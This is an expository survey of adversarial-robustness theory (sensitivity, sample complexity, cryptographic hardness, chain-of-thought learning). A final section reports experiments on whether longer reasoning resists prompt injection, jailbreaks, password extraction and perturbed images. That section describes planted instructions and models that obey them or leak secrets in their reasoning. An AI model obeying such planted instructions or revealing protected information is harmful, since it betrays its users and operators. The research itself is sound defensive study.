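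Nearest neighbor classifiers can still need exponentially many stored points. Hajnal, Liu and Turán (2020) proved this in *Nearest neighbor representations of Boolean functions* for the function that multiplies two bit strings position by position and takes the parity of the results. A small TC0 circuit can compute this function.

The number of points a nearest-neighbor rule must store to compute the parity of n bits depends on where those points may lie. If they can lie anywhere, n + 1 are enough. For example, three-quarters of the bits in 1 0 1 1 are ones, so among the points (0, 0, 0, 0), (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), ..., (1, 1, 1, 1), the string is closest to (¾, ¾, ¾, ¾), which is labeled "odd". If the stored points must be bit strings, as training examples are, the rule needs exponentially many. A small robust classifier can therefore exist even when storing training examples is an impractical way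 to find it.

### Boundaries that are simpler than they need to be

Ordinary training tends to produce a simpler boundary than robustness requires. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained three small networks to separate blobs of points in two colours on a plane. Two had two layers, with 100 or 1,000 units in each, and the third had four layers of 100 units. All three learned boundaries too simple to keep a wide margin around the blobs. Nearest neighbour produced a more winding boundary and was much more robust, though the comparison is shown only in a figure, without error rates.

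A winding boundary need not come from a more complex family of classifiers. Suppose one class consists of the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on, and the other of (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and so on. A diagonal line separates them, but an adversary can cross it by shifting both coordinates by 0.25. A classifier that rounds the coordinates and checks whether their sum is even has a checkerboard boundary and withstands any shift below 0.5. In the version Sanyal and colleagues analysed, the robust family's VC dimension is one lower than that of straight lines, so it is slightly simpler by this measure.

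Sanyal and colleagues proved that, given enough data, any classifier that fits noisy labels perfectly is vulnerable to adversarial examples across much of the input space. This is true even of nearest neighbour, which reproduces every label it stores. When they randomised 15% of the MNIST labels, an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels.

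Better training can also make the same network more robust. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained network labelled about 93% of CIFAR10 training images correctly under attack but only 43.5% of test images. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to another robust training method, accuracy on attacked test images rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points. Park and colleagues trained a network to place images of the same class close together in its internal representation, even under attack. Its accuracy was 57.8% under attack and 91.0% without one, compared with 49.2% and 83.8% for the same architecture after standard adversarial training.

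These gains are good evidence for the learning view because the networks had no additional layers. The gap between training and test images is weaker evidence because too little computation could also produce such a gap. For example, a large single-pass network trained on the planted parity task could memorise its training texts, including their perturbations, and still do no better than chance on new texts.

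### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task in which a weighted sum of the input's coordinates is a robust classifier, but a learner needs more examples to find robust weights than to find weights that are accurate on unperturbed inputs. Each of the d coordinates equals its class average, say +1 or −1, plus random noise, and the two classes have opposite averages.

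With d = 10,000 and noise with a standard deviation of 5, a learner can use a single example, multiplied by its label, as the weights. The weighted sum of a new input from the positive class is then about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But most of each weight is noise. The absolute values of the weights sum to about 40,700, and an adversary with a budget of ½ can shift the weighted sum by half of that, which is twice its average. If the learner averages 25 examples, much of the noise cancels. The absolute values then sum to about 11,700, and the adversary can shift the weighted sum by only 5,800.

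Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than averaging here. At the noise level they consider, the number of examples n for a robust classifier satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\le\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\le c'$$

for constants c and c′, while one example is always enough for an ordinary classifier.

A slightly more expressive classifier can sometimes become robust without the extra examples. In a second task, which resembles Nakkiran's rounding task, linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate can become robust with only one. The learning view and the computation view overlap here, because added expressivity reduces the data needed.

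The experiments fit this explanation. As Schmidt and colleagues enlarged the SVHN training set, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. The later CIFAR10 record also relied on far more training images.

### Training that takes too long

A learner may have enough examples to identify a robust classifier but be unable to find it in a reasonable time. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proved that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, on the order of log N examples are enough to pick one that is nearly as robust. The learner attacks every candidate on these examples and keeps the most robust one.

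The proof depends only on the number of candidates, so it also covers transformers with a chain of thought. With p 16-bit weights, on the order of p examples are enough, however long the chain is. But trying all 2^(16p) settings of the weights is impossible for any useful p.

Bubeck and colleagues also constructed a task on which the search appears unavoidable. A linear classifier separates the two classes, though not robustly. The robust difference between them lies in a few hidden directions, and in all other directions the data look like Gaussian noise. Even along the hidden directions, the averages, variances and many higher moments match those of the noise. A learner that relies on statistical averages of the data, as gradient descent does, needs exponentially many of them to find these directions. The proof doesn't cover nearest neighbour, but Bubeck and colleagues expect that method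 to need exponentially many examples, because an input's distances to the two classes are distributed almost identically.

Degwekar and colleagues sort the possible obstacles into five "worlds":

| World | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no robust classifier exists | some artificial models of image data |
| 2 | robust classifiers exist, but all of them are too slow to run | tasks with a fragile feature and an average-case hard function |
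| 3 | a fast one exists, but learning it takes many more examples | the first task of Schmidt and colleagues |
| 4 | a fast one exists and few examples are enough, but training takes too long | the cryptographic tasks below |
| 5 | a fast one exists and a fast algorithm can learn it | perhaps natural images |

Earlier researchers built a World 4 task from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. The first bit of each input reveals the class, and the remaining bits are the generator's output for one class and truly random for the other. If an adversary erases the first bit, only someone who knows a secret number can tell the classes apart. If the adversary also flips other bits, even that person has to search for the ones that were flipped. In a string of 2,000 bits, there are about 1.3 billion ways to flip three bits and about 10^26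 ways to flip ten, so the robust classifier is fast only against a few flips.

Degwekar and colleagues removed this weakness with an error-correcting code. They also replaced the generator with a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute with a secret key and looks random without it. The resulting classifier withstands changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find it. This result assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. In another version, a learner can learn to generate new labelled examples but still cannot classify robustly.

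Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, which they call a win-win result. Any task that has an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn one yields a one-way function, and so can serve as a basis for encryption. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs of animals could be used for cryptography. They optimistically suggest that natural tasks with an efficient robust classifier belong to World 5, and that researchers have yet to find the right algorithm.

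The theorem only partly supports this optimism. It defines a task as hard to learn if a single efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner. If each learner instead fails against a different adversary, the task would not necessarily yield cryptography. The theorem also counts every polynomial-time classifier as efficient, which includes everything a transformer can compute with a polynomially long chain of thought. Even if images belong to World 5, their robust classifiers might need more serial computation than a single pass can perform.

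### Learning from intermediate steps

In the World 4 tasks, the training data contain only inputs and labels. The tasks could become much easier if the data also included the steps from each input to its label.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* compares training on final answers alone with training on whole chains, for a model that applies the same next-token function T times. Let V be the VC dimension of the functions available for a single step. A learner that sees only final answers may need on the order of T × V examples. For V = 10 and T = 1,000, there is a task on which any such learner with fewer than 5,000 examples will probably be wrong at least a quarter of the time. If the learner sees the whole chain, about V log T examples are enough, because each example shows T applications of the same function.

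*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* later showed that the number need not depend on T at all. With full chains, an error rate of at most e takes at most

$$\frac{c}{e}\left(\log\frac1e+\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples, where δ is the probability that learning fails and c depends only on the single-step functions. With answers alone, the number can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear. *CoT Information* (2025) instead measures how many answers one supervised chain is worth. If a wrong rule gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs but shows a wrong step on 10%, a chain exposes it about ten times as fast.

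The gain in training time may matter more. When the training data include full chains, an efficient algorithm for learning one step also learns the whole computation, whereas learning from answers alone can be intractable. In the task with a pseudorandom function, a chain that showed enough of the calculation might reveal the key. A chain of thought could then help with robustness even though limited expressivity was not the obstacle.

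These theorems bound ordinary error on random inputs and say nothing about adversarial loss. A simple argument connects the two when the adversary has few options. Suppose it can choose among N versions of each input, and the learner trains on randomly chosen versions with correct chains. Each input that the adversary can turn into an error has at least one bad version out of N, so

$$\text{adversarial loss}\le N\times\text{ordinary error on random versions}$$

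In the parity task with 100 bits, the text has 301 tokens and the adversary may replace one, which gives N = 302. An ordinary error below 1 in 30,200 then guarantees an adversarial loss of at most 1%. The theorem on full chains gives the number of examples needed to reach that error, and this number doesn't depend on the chain's length. For a CIFAR10 photograph with a budget of 8 brightness levels, N can be as large as 17^3072, or about 10^3,780, so the argument is useless there.

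Someone also has to supply the chains. This is easy for parity, but nobody knows what intermediate steps a robust classifier of photographs should write. People recognise cats reliably without being able to list the steps. Sanyal and colleagues tested a much weaker form of extra supervision. They trained a network on the 100 detailed classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset, then merged its outputs into broader classes. This network made fewer errors under attack than one trained directly on the broader classes.

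### Inputs longer than the training examples

A model may learn its chains perfectly on short inputs and fail on longer ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, proved a limit on generalisation to longer inputs using C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting tokens and comparing the counts. Tasks with a C-RASP program tend to be the ones on which trained transformers keep working on longer inputs, and in an idealised model of training this is guaranteed.

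Kraus and colleagues showed that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual position encodings, a yes-or-no problem is in TC0 if a C-RASP program can write its chain of thought. For a problem outside TC0, idealised training therefore keeps failing at some greater length, however long the training examples become. Suitable weights still exist, but training on short examples is not guaranteed to find them.

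This result is awkward for robust classification. At logarithmic precision, chain of thought adds expressivity only for functions outside TC0, such as the permutation product, and the guarantee of generalising to longer inputs disappears for those same functions.

A vocabulary that grows with the input removes the limit. Kraus and colleagues mark each position with its own "signpost" token, so the model can find the next item by matching signposts. They also record the old value with each change, such as 1 → 0, so the model can work out the current value by counting changes instead of searching for the latest entry. With both techniques, a transformer can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, again in an idealised model of training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies gradient descent itself. According to Kraus and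 colleagues, it proves that transformers can learn to track permutations at greater lengths than those seen in training, but its proof also needs a growing vocabulary.

The format matters even for parity, which is in TC0. Kraus and colleagues cite Kim and Suzuki as an example of how better-structured steps improve generalisation on parity. In Kraus and colleagues' own format, the model alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more token than there are ones in the input. For 1 1 0 1, it writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last token is the answer. Small transformers trained on this format still worked at twice the training length, while those trained on a more obvious format failed. On products of permutations, signposts alone extended the range to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change records improved results further.

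None of these experiments involved an adversary. If an adversary can edit the signposts, replacing one could send the model to the wrong item, so a robust system would have to add them after the attack or protect them with redundancy. The length limit matters mainly for text, because photographs in a given dataset all have the same size, and a model that classifies them never has to handle a longer input than it saw in training.

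## Whether a long serial computation can be stable under small changes

Parity and the permutation product, the standard examples of what chain of thought makes possible, are as unstable as a function can be. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, and replacing any permutation in a list with another changes the product. A robust classifier has to keep its label when an adversary makes such a change. If every function that needs a long chain were this unstable, chain of thought could not help with robustness. Whether they all are depends on where the classifier has to be stable, on every possible input or only near the inputs that occur in the data.

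Theorists measure a function's instability by its sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of single-bit flips that change f(x), and the sensitivity of f, written s(f), is the largest such number over all inputs. Parity of n bits has sensitivity n at every input. AND has sensitivity n when all the bits are 1, but 0 at any input with two or more zeros. A non-constant function cannot have sensitivity 0 everywhere, because if we change one input into another with a different label one bit at a time, at least one flip must change the label. Such a function can therefore be stable everywhere only in the sense that s(f) stays small as inputs grow.

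### Stability on every input

Functions that are stable in this sense are easy to compute. *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) proves this using a vote among neighbours, which are strings that differ from an input in one bit. If f has sensitivity s, at most s neighbours of x have a different label from x, so f(x) is the majority label among any 2s + 1 neighbours.

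Suppose s = 1 and the strings have 100 bits. The labels of the 5,051 strings with at most two ones determine all the others. A string with three ones has three neighbours with two ones, and its label is the majority label among them. The labels of the strings with three ones then determine the labels of those with four, and so on. Gopalan and colleagues refined this idea to construct tree-shaped circuits of depth O(s log n) and size n^O(s) for every function of sensitivity s.

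They also showed that such functions withstand random noise on every input. If each bit flips independently with probability δ, the label changes with probability below 2δs, which is less than 4% for s = 2 and δ = 1%. An adversary can change the label with one flip if the input has a sensitive bit, so low sensitivity protects much better against noise than against attack.

In 2015 it was still a conjecture that low sensitivity implies a shallow decision tree. A decision tree reads one bit at a time and chooses the next bit by what it has read so far, and its depth D(f) is the largest number of bits it may have to read. Huang (2019), in *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*, supplied the missing step in a proof of about two pages. It concerns the degree of f. Every Boolean function equals exactly one polynomial in its bits without squared terms; for example,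 the parity of two bits is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has degree 2. Huang proved that

$$\deg(f)\le s(f)^2$$

The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose f has n bits and degree n. Then f does not agree with parity on exactly half of the inputs, so either f or its opposite agrees with parity on more than half of them. Call this set V.
2. Two neighbours have different parities. If both are in V, they therefore have different labels, and the flip between them counts towards the sensitivity.
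3. Any set of more than half of the inputs contains one with at least √n neighbours in the same set. To prove this, Huang wrote the table of which inputs are neighbours as a matrix and changed some of its ones to minus ones, so that its square is n times the identity. Half of its eigenvalues are then √n. Keeping only the rows and columns in V leaves an eigenvalue of at least √n, and no eigenvalue can exceed the largest number of neighbours. Hence s(f) is at least √n.
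4. If the degree is only k, fix the bits outside one of the largest terms at 0 and apply the argument to the other k bits.

Two older inequalities turn this into a bound on decision trees. They use block sensitivity, bs(f), which is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that flipping any one whole group changes the output. As Huang notes, bs(f) is at most deg(f)². Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *Degree vs. Approximate Degree and Quantum Implications of Huang's Sensitivity Theorem*, cite the other, D(f) ≤ bs(f)·deg(f). Together they give

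$$D(f)\le \mathrm{bs}(f)\cdot\deg(f)\le s(f)^4\cdot s(f)^2=s(f)^6$$

A function of sensitivity 2 thus has a decision tree that reads at most 64 bits, however long the input is. A circuit can check all paths through such a tree at once, with one AND gate for each path and an OR gate that combines the paths ending in 1. If the sensitivity is constant, the circuit's depth and size are also constant, and a chain of thought is unnecessary.

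For very small sensitivities, an older theorem by Simon, cited by Gopalan and colleagues, is enough. It shows that f depends on at most s·4^s bits, or 32 for s = 2. Huang's theorem matters more as sensitivity grows. For s = 10, Simon's bound is about 10.5 million bits and Huang's is 1 million. The true figure may be lower, since the largest gap between tree depth and sensitivity that Aaronson and colleagues list is cubic. Huang knew of functions whose block sensitivity is roughly the square of their sensitivity, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a 2026 result that this gap can be larger than quadratic.

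A function with moderate sensitivity can still involve some serial work. Suppose a table has 1,024 entries, each containing the 10-bit address of another entry, and a function starts at the first entry, follows the addresses through 20 entries, and outputs the last bit of the final one. On any input, the answer depends on at most 200 of the 10,240 bits, so the sensitivity is at most 200. Yet each lookup needs the result of the one before, and the usual parallel method, which repeatedly doubles the length of every jump, takes more rounds as the path grows. Functions that are stable everywhere can therefore involve short chains, but not chains like the running parity of a whole text.

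### Stability only near the data

Adversarial loss depends only on inputs within the perturbation budget of the data, so a robust classifier may be arbitrarily unstable elsewhere. Huang's theorem and the inequalities above require a function's sensitivity to be low on all 2ⁿ strings, so they don't limit such a classifier. Aaronson and colleagues illustrate how much this condition matters in a different setting. A quantum algorithm can reduce the number of bits read to the fourth root at best when a function is defined on all strings, but the saving can be exponential when the function is defined on only some of them.

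A function can be stable near the data and still be hard to compute, as in the planted tasks built with error-correcting codes. In these tasks, the label is constant around every codeword, within the distance the code can correct, but the classifier still has to compute the hard function g.

If g is parity and each bit is repeated three times, the codeword 111 000 111 111 has sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes the majority in any group. The text 110 001 110 101 decodes to the same four bits, but each group is split two to one. Flipping either of the two agreeing bits in a group reverses its majority and therefore the parity, so 8 of the 12 possible flips change the label.

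Every classifier that gives the right parity on all codewords has this instability. Suppose a function f does so for n message bits. Replacing the three copies of each bit in f's polynomial with the single bit they copy produces the polynomial for the parity of n bits, which has degree n. This substitution cannot raise the degree, so f has degree at least n, and by Huang's theorem some text has at least √n sensitive bits. For 100 message bits, some text has at least ten bits that each change the label when flipped. Robustness only requires that no such text be a codeword.

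Extra depth can therefore help if robustness means stability near the data, as nearly all research on adversarial examples defines it, and if the classes are far enough apart. Classes of photographs are, according to the distances Yang and colleagues measured. Classes of ordinary text often are not, since inserting the word "not" can reverse the correct label of a review, and no classifier can label both versions correctly while ignoring the change. Separation between classes allows a robust classifier to be a deep computation, but it doesn't show that depth is necessary.

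### Sensitivity and what transformers learn

Instability away from the data still matters for training. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, studied average sensitivity, which is the sensitivity at an input averaged over all strings of a given length. For strings of 99 bits, some examples are:

| Function | Largest sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
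| parity | 99 | 99 |
| parity of 33 bits, each written three times | 66 | 49.5 |
| majority | 50 | about 8 |
| the first bit | 1 | 1 |

Changing one of n tokens usually shifts an average over all positions by only about 1/n. For that change to alter the answer on a long input, the model has to amplify this small difference. It can do so with large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and greatly magnifies differences when the vector's entries are nearly equal. But this amplification also magnifies the effect of small changes in the weights.

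Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer which computes a sensitive function is therefore fragile. Suppose its outputs are +1 and −1, its vectors have length d, and d is more than 12 times the number of layers L. After a tiny random change to the weights, the average squared change in its output on long inputs is at least about

$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

This is close to 1 for parity, however small the change, but approaches 0 for majority. Weights that compute parity exist, but they are isolated points. Gradient descent has trouble finding them, and even the slightest deviation from one causes errors on long enough inputs.

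This was tested on transformers trained to compute parity, majority, the first bit and the mean at input lengths from 4 to 30. The measured fragility rose steadily with length for parity and was orders of magnitude lower for the other three. In another experiment, models were trained on the labels that a random function assigned to 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings. Their predictions for the remaining strings followed a less sensitive function than the true one.

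Other work also finds that transformers tend toward functions with low sensitivity. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that, with random weights, transformers tend to compute less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input in order. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proved that, on long enough inputs, a random transformer has probability 1 of computing a function with sensitivity 0 on at least some strings. A Boolean function chosen at random has one such string on average, whatever the input length.

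These limits may matter little for short inputs. According to the 2026 proof, transformers should be unable to learn to output the first bit, because that function has sensitivity 1 on every string, yet they learn it at practical lengths. Hahn and Rofin's theorem likewise describes very long inputs. It also covers only models that read the whole input in both directions, and it concerns how good weights are arranged rather than the training process.

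Low average sensitivity and stability near the data are different properties, though they may go together in practice. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues found a correlation between lower sensitivity and better robustness. But the two properties conflict on the planted parity task, where the preference for low sensitivity favours the wrong classifier. That classifier copies the first token, which the adversary can erase, and has sensitivity 1. The robust classifier has an average sensitivity of about half the length of the text.

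Chain of thought removes much of the difficulty with learning. To compute parity step by step, the model needs only the previous running parity and one new bit, so each step has sensitivity 2. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step is also constant for any finite automaton. In their experiments, fragility stayed low for parity with intermediate steps even at lengths of around 300. This helps explain why chains help on tasks inside TC0, where circuit complexity predicts no benefit. Amiri and colleagues point out that the average sensitivity of multiplication and the median grows in proportion to input length. For finite automata, the same obstacle arises exactly when the task is outside AC0.

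A computation can remain unstable even when each step is made less sensitive. If an adversary flips one bit of an uncoded text, every later running parity is wrong, including the last. In the coded version, the majority vote in each step stops a single altered copy from affecting the running parity, and the step still depends on only four symbols. So a chain can have steps that are easy to learn and an answer that is stable near the data, if the input contains enough redundancy and the steps use it.

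### Mistakes along the chain

A model can also make mistakes of its own. Suppose each step fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the result. A chain of 1,000 steps then succeeds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the model instead carries out each step three times and continues with the most common result, a step fails only if at least two attempts do. That happens with probability of about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million, and the whole chain succeeds 99.7% of the time. If the voting itself is free of errors, the success rates are:

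| Steps | One attempt per step | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.7% | 99.999% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 97% | 99.99% |
| 1 million | practically 0 | 5% | 99% |

The number of attempts per step needs to grow only logarithmically with the chain's length, because the chance of a failed vote falls exponentially as attempts are added. Long chains are therefore practical as long as failures are independent and each attempt is right more often than not.

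Voting at every step works much better than voting once at the end. On parity, two mistakes cancel, so a single chain of 1,000 steps with the same error rate ends on the right answer about 57% of the time. Running three complete chains and voting on their answers raises this to only 60%. Making three attempts at each step and voting on the result takes the same total number of attempts and raises accuracy to 99.7%.

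An adversary breaks the assumption of independence. All three attempts read the same altered input, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead the others. If the model always picks its most probable token, the three attempts are identical and voting has no effect. The adversary also chooses its change after looking for weak points, so an average failure rate of 0.001 does not predict the failure rate under attack. Voting reduces errors only when a single attempt succeeds more than half the time. If the adversary finds a change that makes a single attempt at a step fail 90% of the time, a majority of three fails 97% of the time.

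Redundancy in the input does not have this weakness, because three copies of each symbol withstand any single change, even one chosen by an adversary. But the copies protect only against changes to the input. Repeated attempts still help against the model's own random errors, so a robust chain may need both.

### How a change to the input spreads

Few theorists have studied how a perturbation travels through a chain of thought. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, model the chain as a function applied repeatedly, computing each new state from the previous state and the input. They assume that a change in the previous state changes the new state by at most γ times as much, and that a change in the input adds at most C times its size.

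If the adversary shifts the input by δ, the output after K steps then moves by at most

$$\left(A\gamma^K+\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\gamma^K\right)\right)\|\delta\|$$

where A is the largest shift after the first step, per unit of δ. Wang and colleagues assume that γ is below 1, so that each step shrinks differences between states. They conclude that longer chains dampen perturbations without ever removing them, because the model rereads the altered input at every step.

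Only the second half of this conclusion follows from the bound. The chain starts from the same blank state for both inputs, so A is at most C, which is less than C/(1 − γ). The bound therefore rises with the number of steps. For A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two, and close to 2 after many. It would fall only if the perturbation had already changed the starting state a great deal. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the variation in answers between prompts fell as chains grew longer and then levelled off, but the bound doesn't explain why.

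The assumption that γ is below 1 also excludes the tasks for which long chains are useful. If γ = 0.9, any difference between two states shrinks to under 1% of its original size within 44 steps, unless the input renews it. A model computing a running product of permutations has to preserve such differences, because two lists that differ only in their first permutation have different products at every later step. A chain with γ = 0.9 also gains little from running much longer than 44 steps, since its state has nearly settled by then, so stability on all inputs, like low sensitivity, makes a long computation unnecessary.

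A model can avoid this conflict by using clearly separated states. Suppose it stores the running parity as a number near 0 or 1 and rounds it after each step. Rounding removes an error of 0.2 but preserves the difference between 0 and 1. Writing a token has a similar effect, because the model reduces a vector to one symbol from a fixed list, and the next step reads only that symbol and the earlier text. A latent chain of thought passes on the vector itself, so it lacks this correction unless training produces an equivalent.

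In the 1990s, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen studied recurrent networks that update a fixed set of real numbers, and proved that even a very small amount of noise in those numbers reduces the networks to the power of finite automata. Without noise, a network could store an unlimited amount of information in the digits of a single number, but noise erases all except the first few. A finite automaton can still multiply a list of permutations, so noise alone does not rule out long serial computations. The limit also doesn't apply to a chain of written tokens, because its memory grows with its length.

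Rounding helps only while errors stay below the threshold. Once a perturbation changes a token, the model treats the wrong token as correct, and the full error carries into later steps. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work by Cui and colleagues that found a similar trade-off, in which more coherent chains are better at correcting errors but more vulnerable to noise in their intermediate steps.

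## Whether experiments with longer reasoning point to expressivity

A long chain of thought can be stable near the data, so it could in principle make a real model more robust. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often attacks succeed as a model reasons for longer. Longer reasoning lowered the success rate in some experiments, made no difference in others and raised it in a few. No group tested whether the gains come from computing functions that a single pass cannot compute, and most of the tasks do not seem to require such functions.

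In many of these attacks, the attacker can add whole paragraphs to a text rather than only make small perturbations. The attacker succeeds if the model gives a particular wrong answer, obeys a planted instruction or helps with a forbidden request. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker succeeds.

### OpenAI's results by task

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues published the first large study, *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI, and varied the length of the reasoning by requesting more or less effort. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what form an attack would take.

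In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic or competition maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The attacks included long series of misleading examples, messages that another language model revised after each failure, and input vectors that the attacker optimised with access to the model's weights.

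| Task | Attacker's aim | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and maths problems | a particular wrong answer | success usually fell towards zero |
| Questions answered from a web page with planted instructions | a particular word | success fell to zero in most settings |
| Forbidden requests combined with known attacks | forbidden help | robustness rose almost steadily |
| Forbidden requests that the attacker could reword freely | forbidden help | little or no change |
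| Perturbed photographs | a wrong label | success fell slightly |

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the failure on reworded requests to ambiguity. Many of these requests were for information that also has harmless uses. Once the attacker had removed the harmful intent, answering might no longer have broken the model's rules, but the automatic grader still counted an answer as a success for the attacker. A robust classifier can't exist where the correct label is unclear, so these cases provide little evidence about computation.

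Forty people also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused against the lowest level, and 19% against the highest.

More reasoning did not always help, even on the maths problems. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, attacks succeeded more often as reasoning increased, then less often, probably because a model that barely reasons cannot follow the attacker's instructions either. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the longest reasoning than on answers of median length. This shows that a long chain can be unproductive, but not that length does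 harm, because confusing inputs may cause both long chains and errors.

### Open models and visible reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they made it answer, and if it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" so it would continue.

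QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its rate of keeping a password secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning brought no such gain on direct harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused around 70% of them at every length.

These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead, the effect reversed. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases with no trace of planted instructions in the reasoning fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose to 16,000. Robustness fell by about 60% on the password task and, across models, by 20% to 40% on harmful requests.

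They explain the reversal with a simple probability argument. Suppose each token has a probability of at least p of revealing something it should not, whatever came before it. A chain of L tokens then contains at least one such token with probability

$$\Pr[\text{at least one harmful token}]\ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

For p = 0.0001, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The minimum risk may not be constant, because a model that has decided to refuse may become less likely to write anything harmful. Still, adding tokens to a visible chain cannot remove a secret the model has already written.

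The argument concerns what the attacker can read, not whether the final label is right. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants an instruction usually cares only about the model's final output, while one seeking a password can take it from the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove every risk, because a model may be able to act before it answers. In a simulation where a model could call external tools while reasoning, its robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

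Two tests on 2026 models found much smaller benefits from longer reasoning, or none. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) measured attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra through planted instructions at three levels of reasoning effort, without retraining the attacker for each level. *RedPhys* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 400 cases with reasoning off, medium and high.

| Model and attack | Low or off | Medium | High |
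|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, planted instructions, one attempt | 19.4% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, planted instructions, ten attempts | 48.4% | 45.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, planted instructions | 54.6% | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strongest image attack | 53.1% | 54.0% | 53.4% |

The medium and high settings of Qwen3.5-9B produced answers of almost the same length, about 2,000 tokens, so the experiment effectively compares reasoning with no reasoning. Reasoning made this model more likely to follow planted instructions, and it did not help against two other image attacks. The effect of longer reasoning depends on the model and the task. If too few serial steps were the main reason for these failures, the benefit should be more consistent.

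### A benefit that depends on earlier training

Perturbed photographs come closest to the adversarial examples that the theory describes. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a set of 200 such photographs, the most reasoning OpenAI's researchers tested cut attack success on their vision model only from 46% to 39%. The model labelled roughly 90% of the unperturbed versions correctly.

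To explain this, McDonald and colleagues proposed that inference-time compute adds more robustness the more closely a model's training data reflects the components of the attacked inputs. Reasoning protects a model by helping it follow instructions, such as to ignore text in an image. A model that cannot follow such instructions when an image is perturbed therefore gains little from reasoning about them.

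They tested this on three similar vision-language models with different amounts of earlier adversarial training. LLaVA had none. FARE had light adversarial training of its image encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors. Delta2 had extensive adversarial training of both the encoder and the full model. On four benchmarks under attack, LLaVA averaged 1.0, FARE 20.1 and Delta2 61.5.

In the first experiment, the picture contained unwanted text, and the attacker perturbed the pixels to make the model repeat it. The researchers measured the attacker's loss, which is high when the model gives the unwanted text a low probability. They then added an instruction not to let text in the picture influence the answer. After 300 steps of the attack, the results were:

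| Model | Earlier adversarial training | Attacker's loss without the instruction | Attacker's loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | none | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| FARE | light | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The models wrote no reasoning in this experiment. The researchers supplied the start of the answer, a harmless description of the picture, and measured how likely the unwanted text was to follow. The instruction helped only when the supplied description obeyed it. It had little effect without a supplied beginning, and random tokens did not help either.

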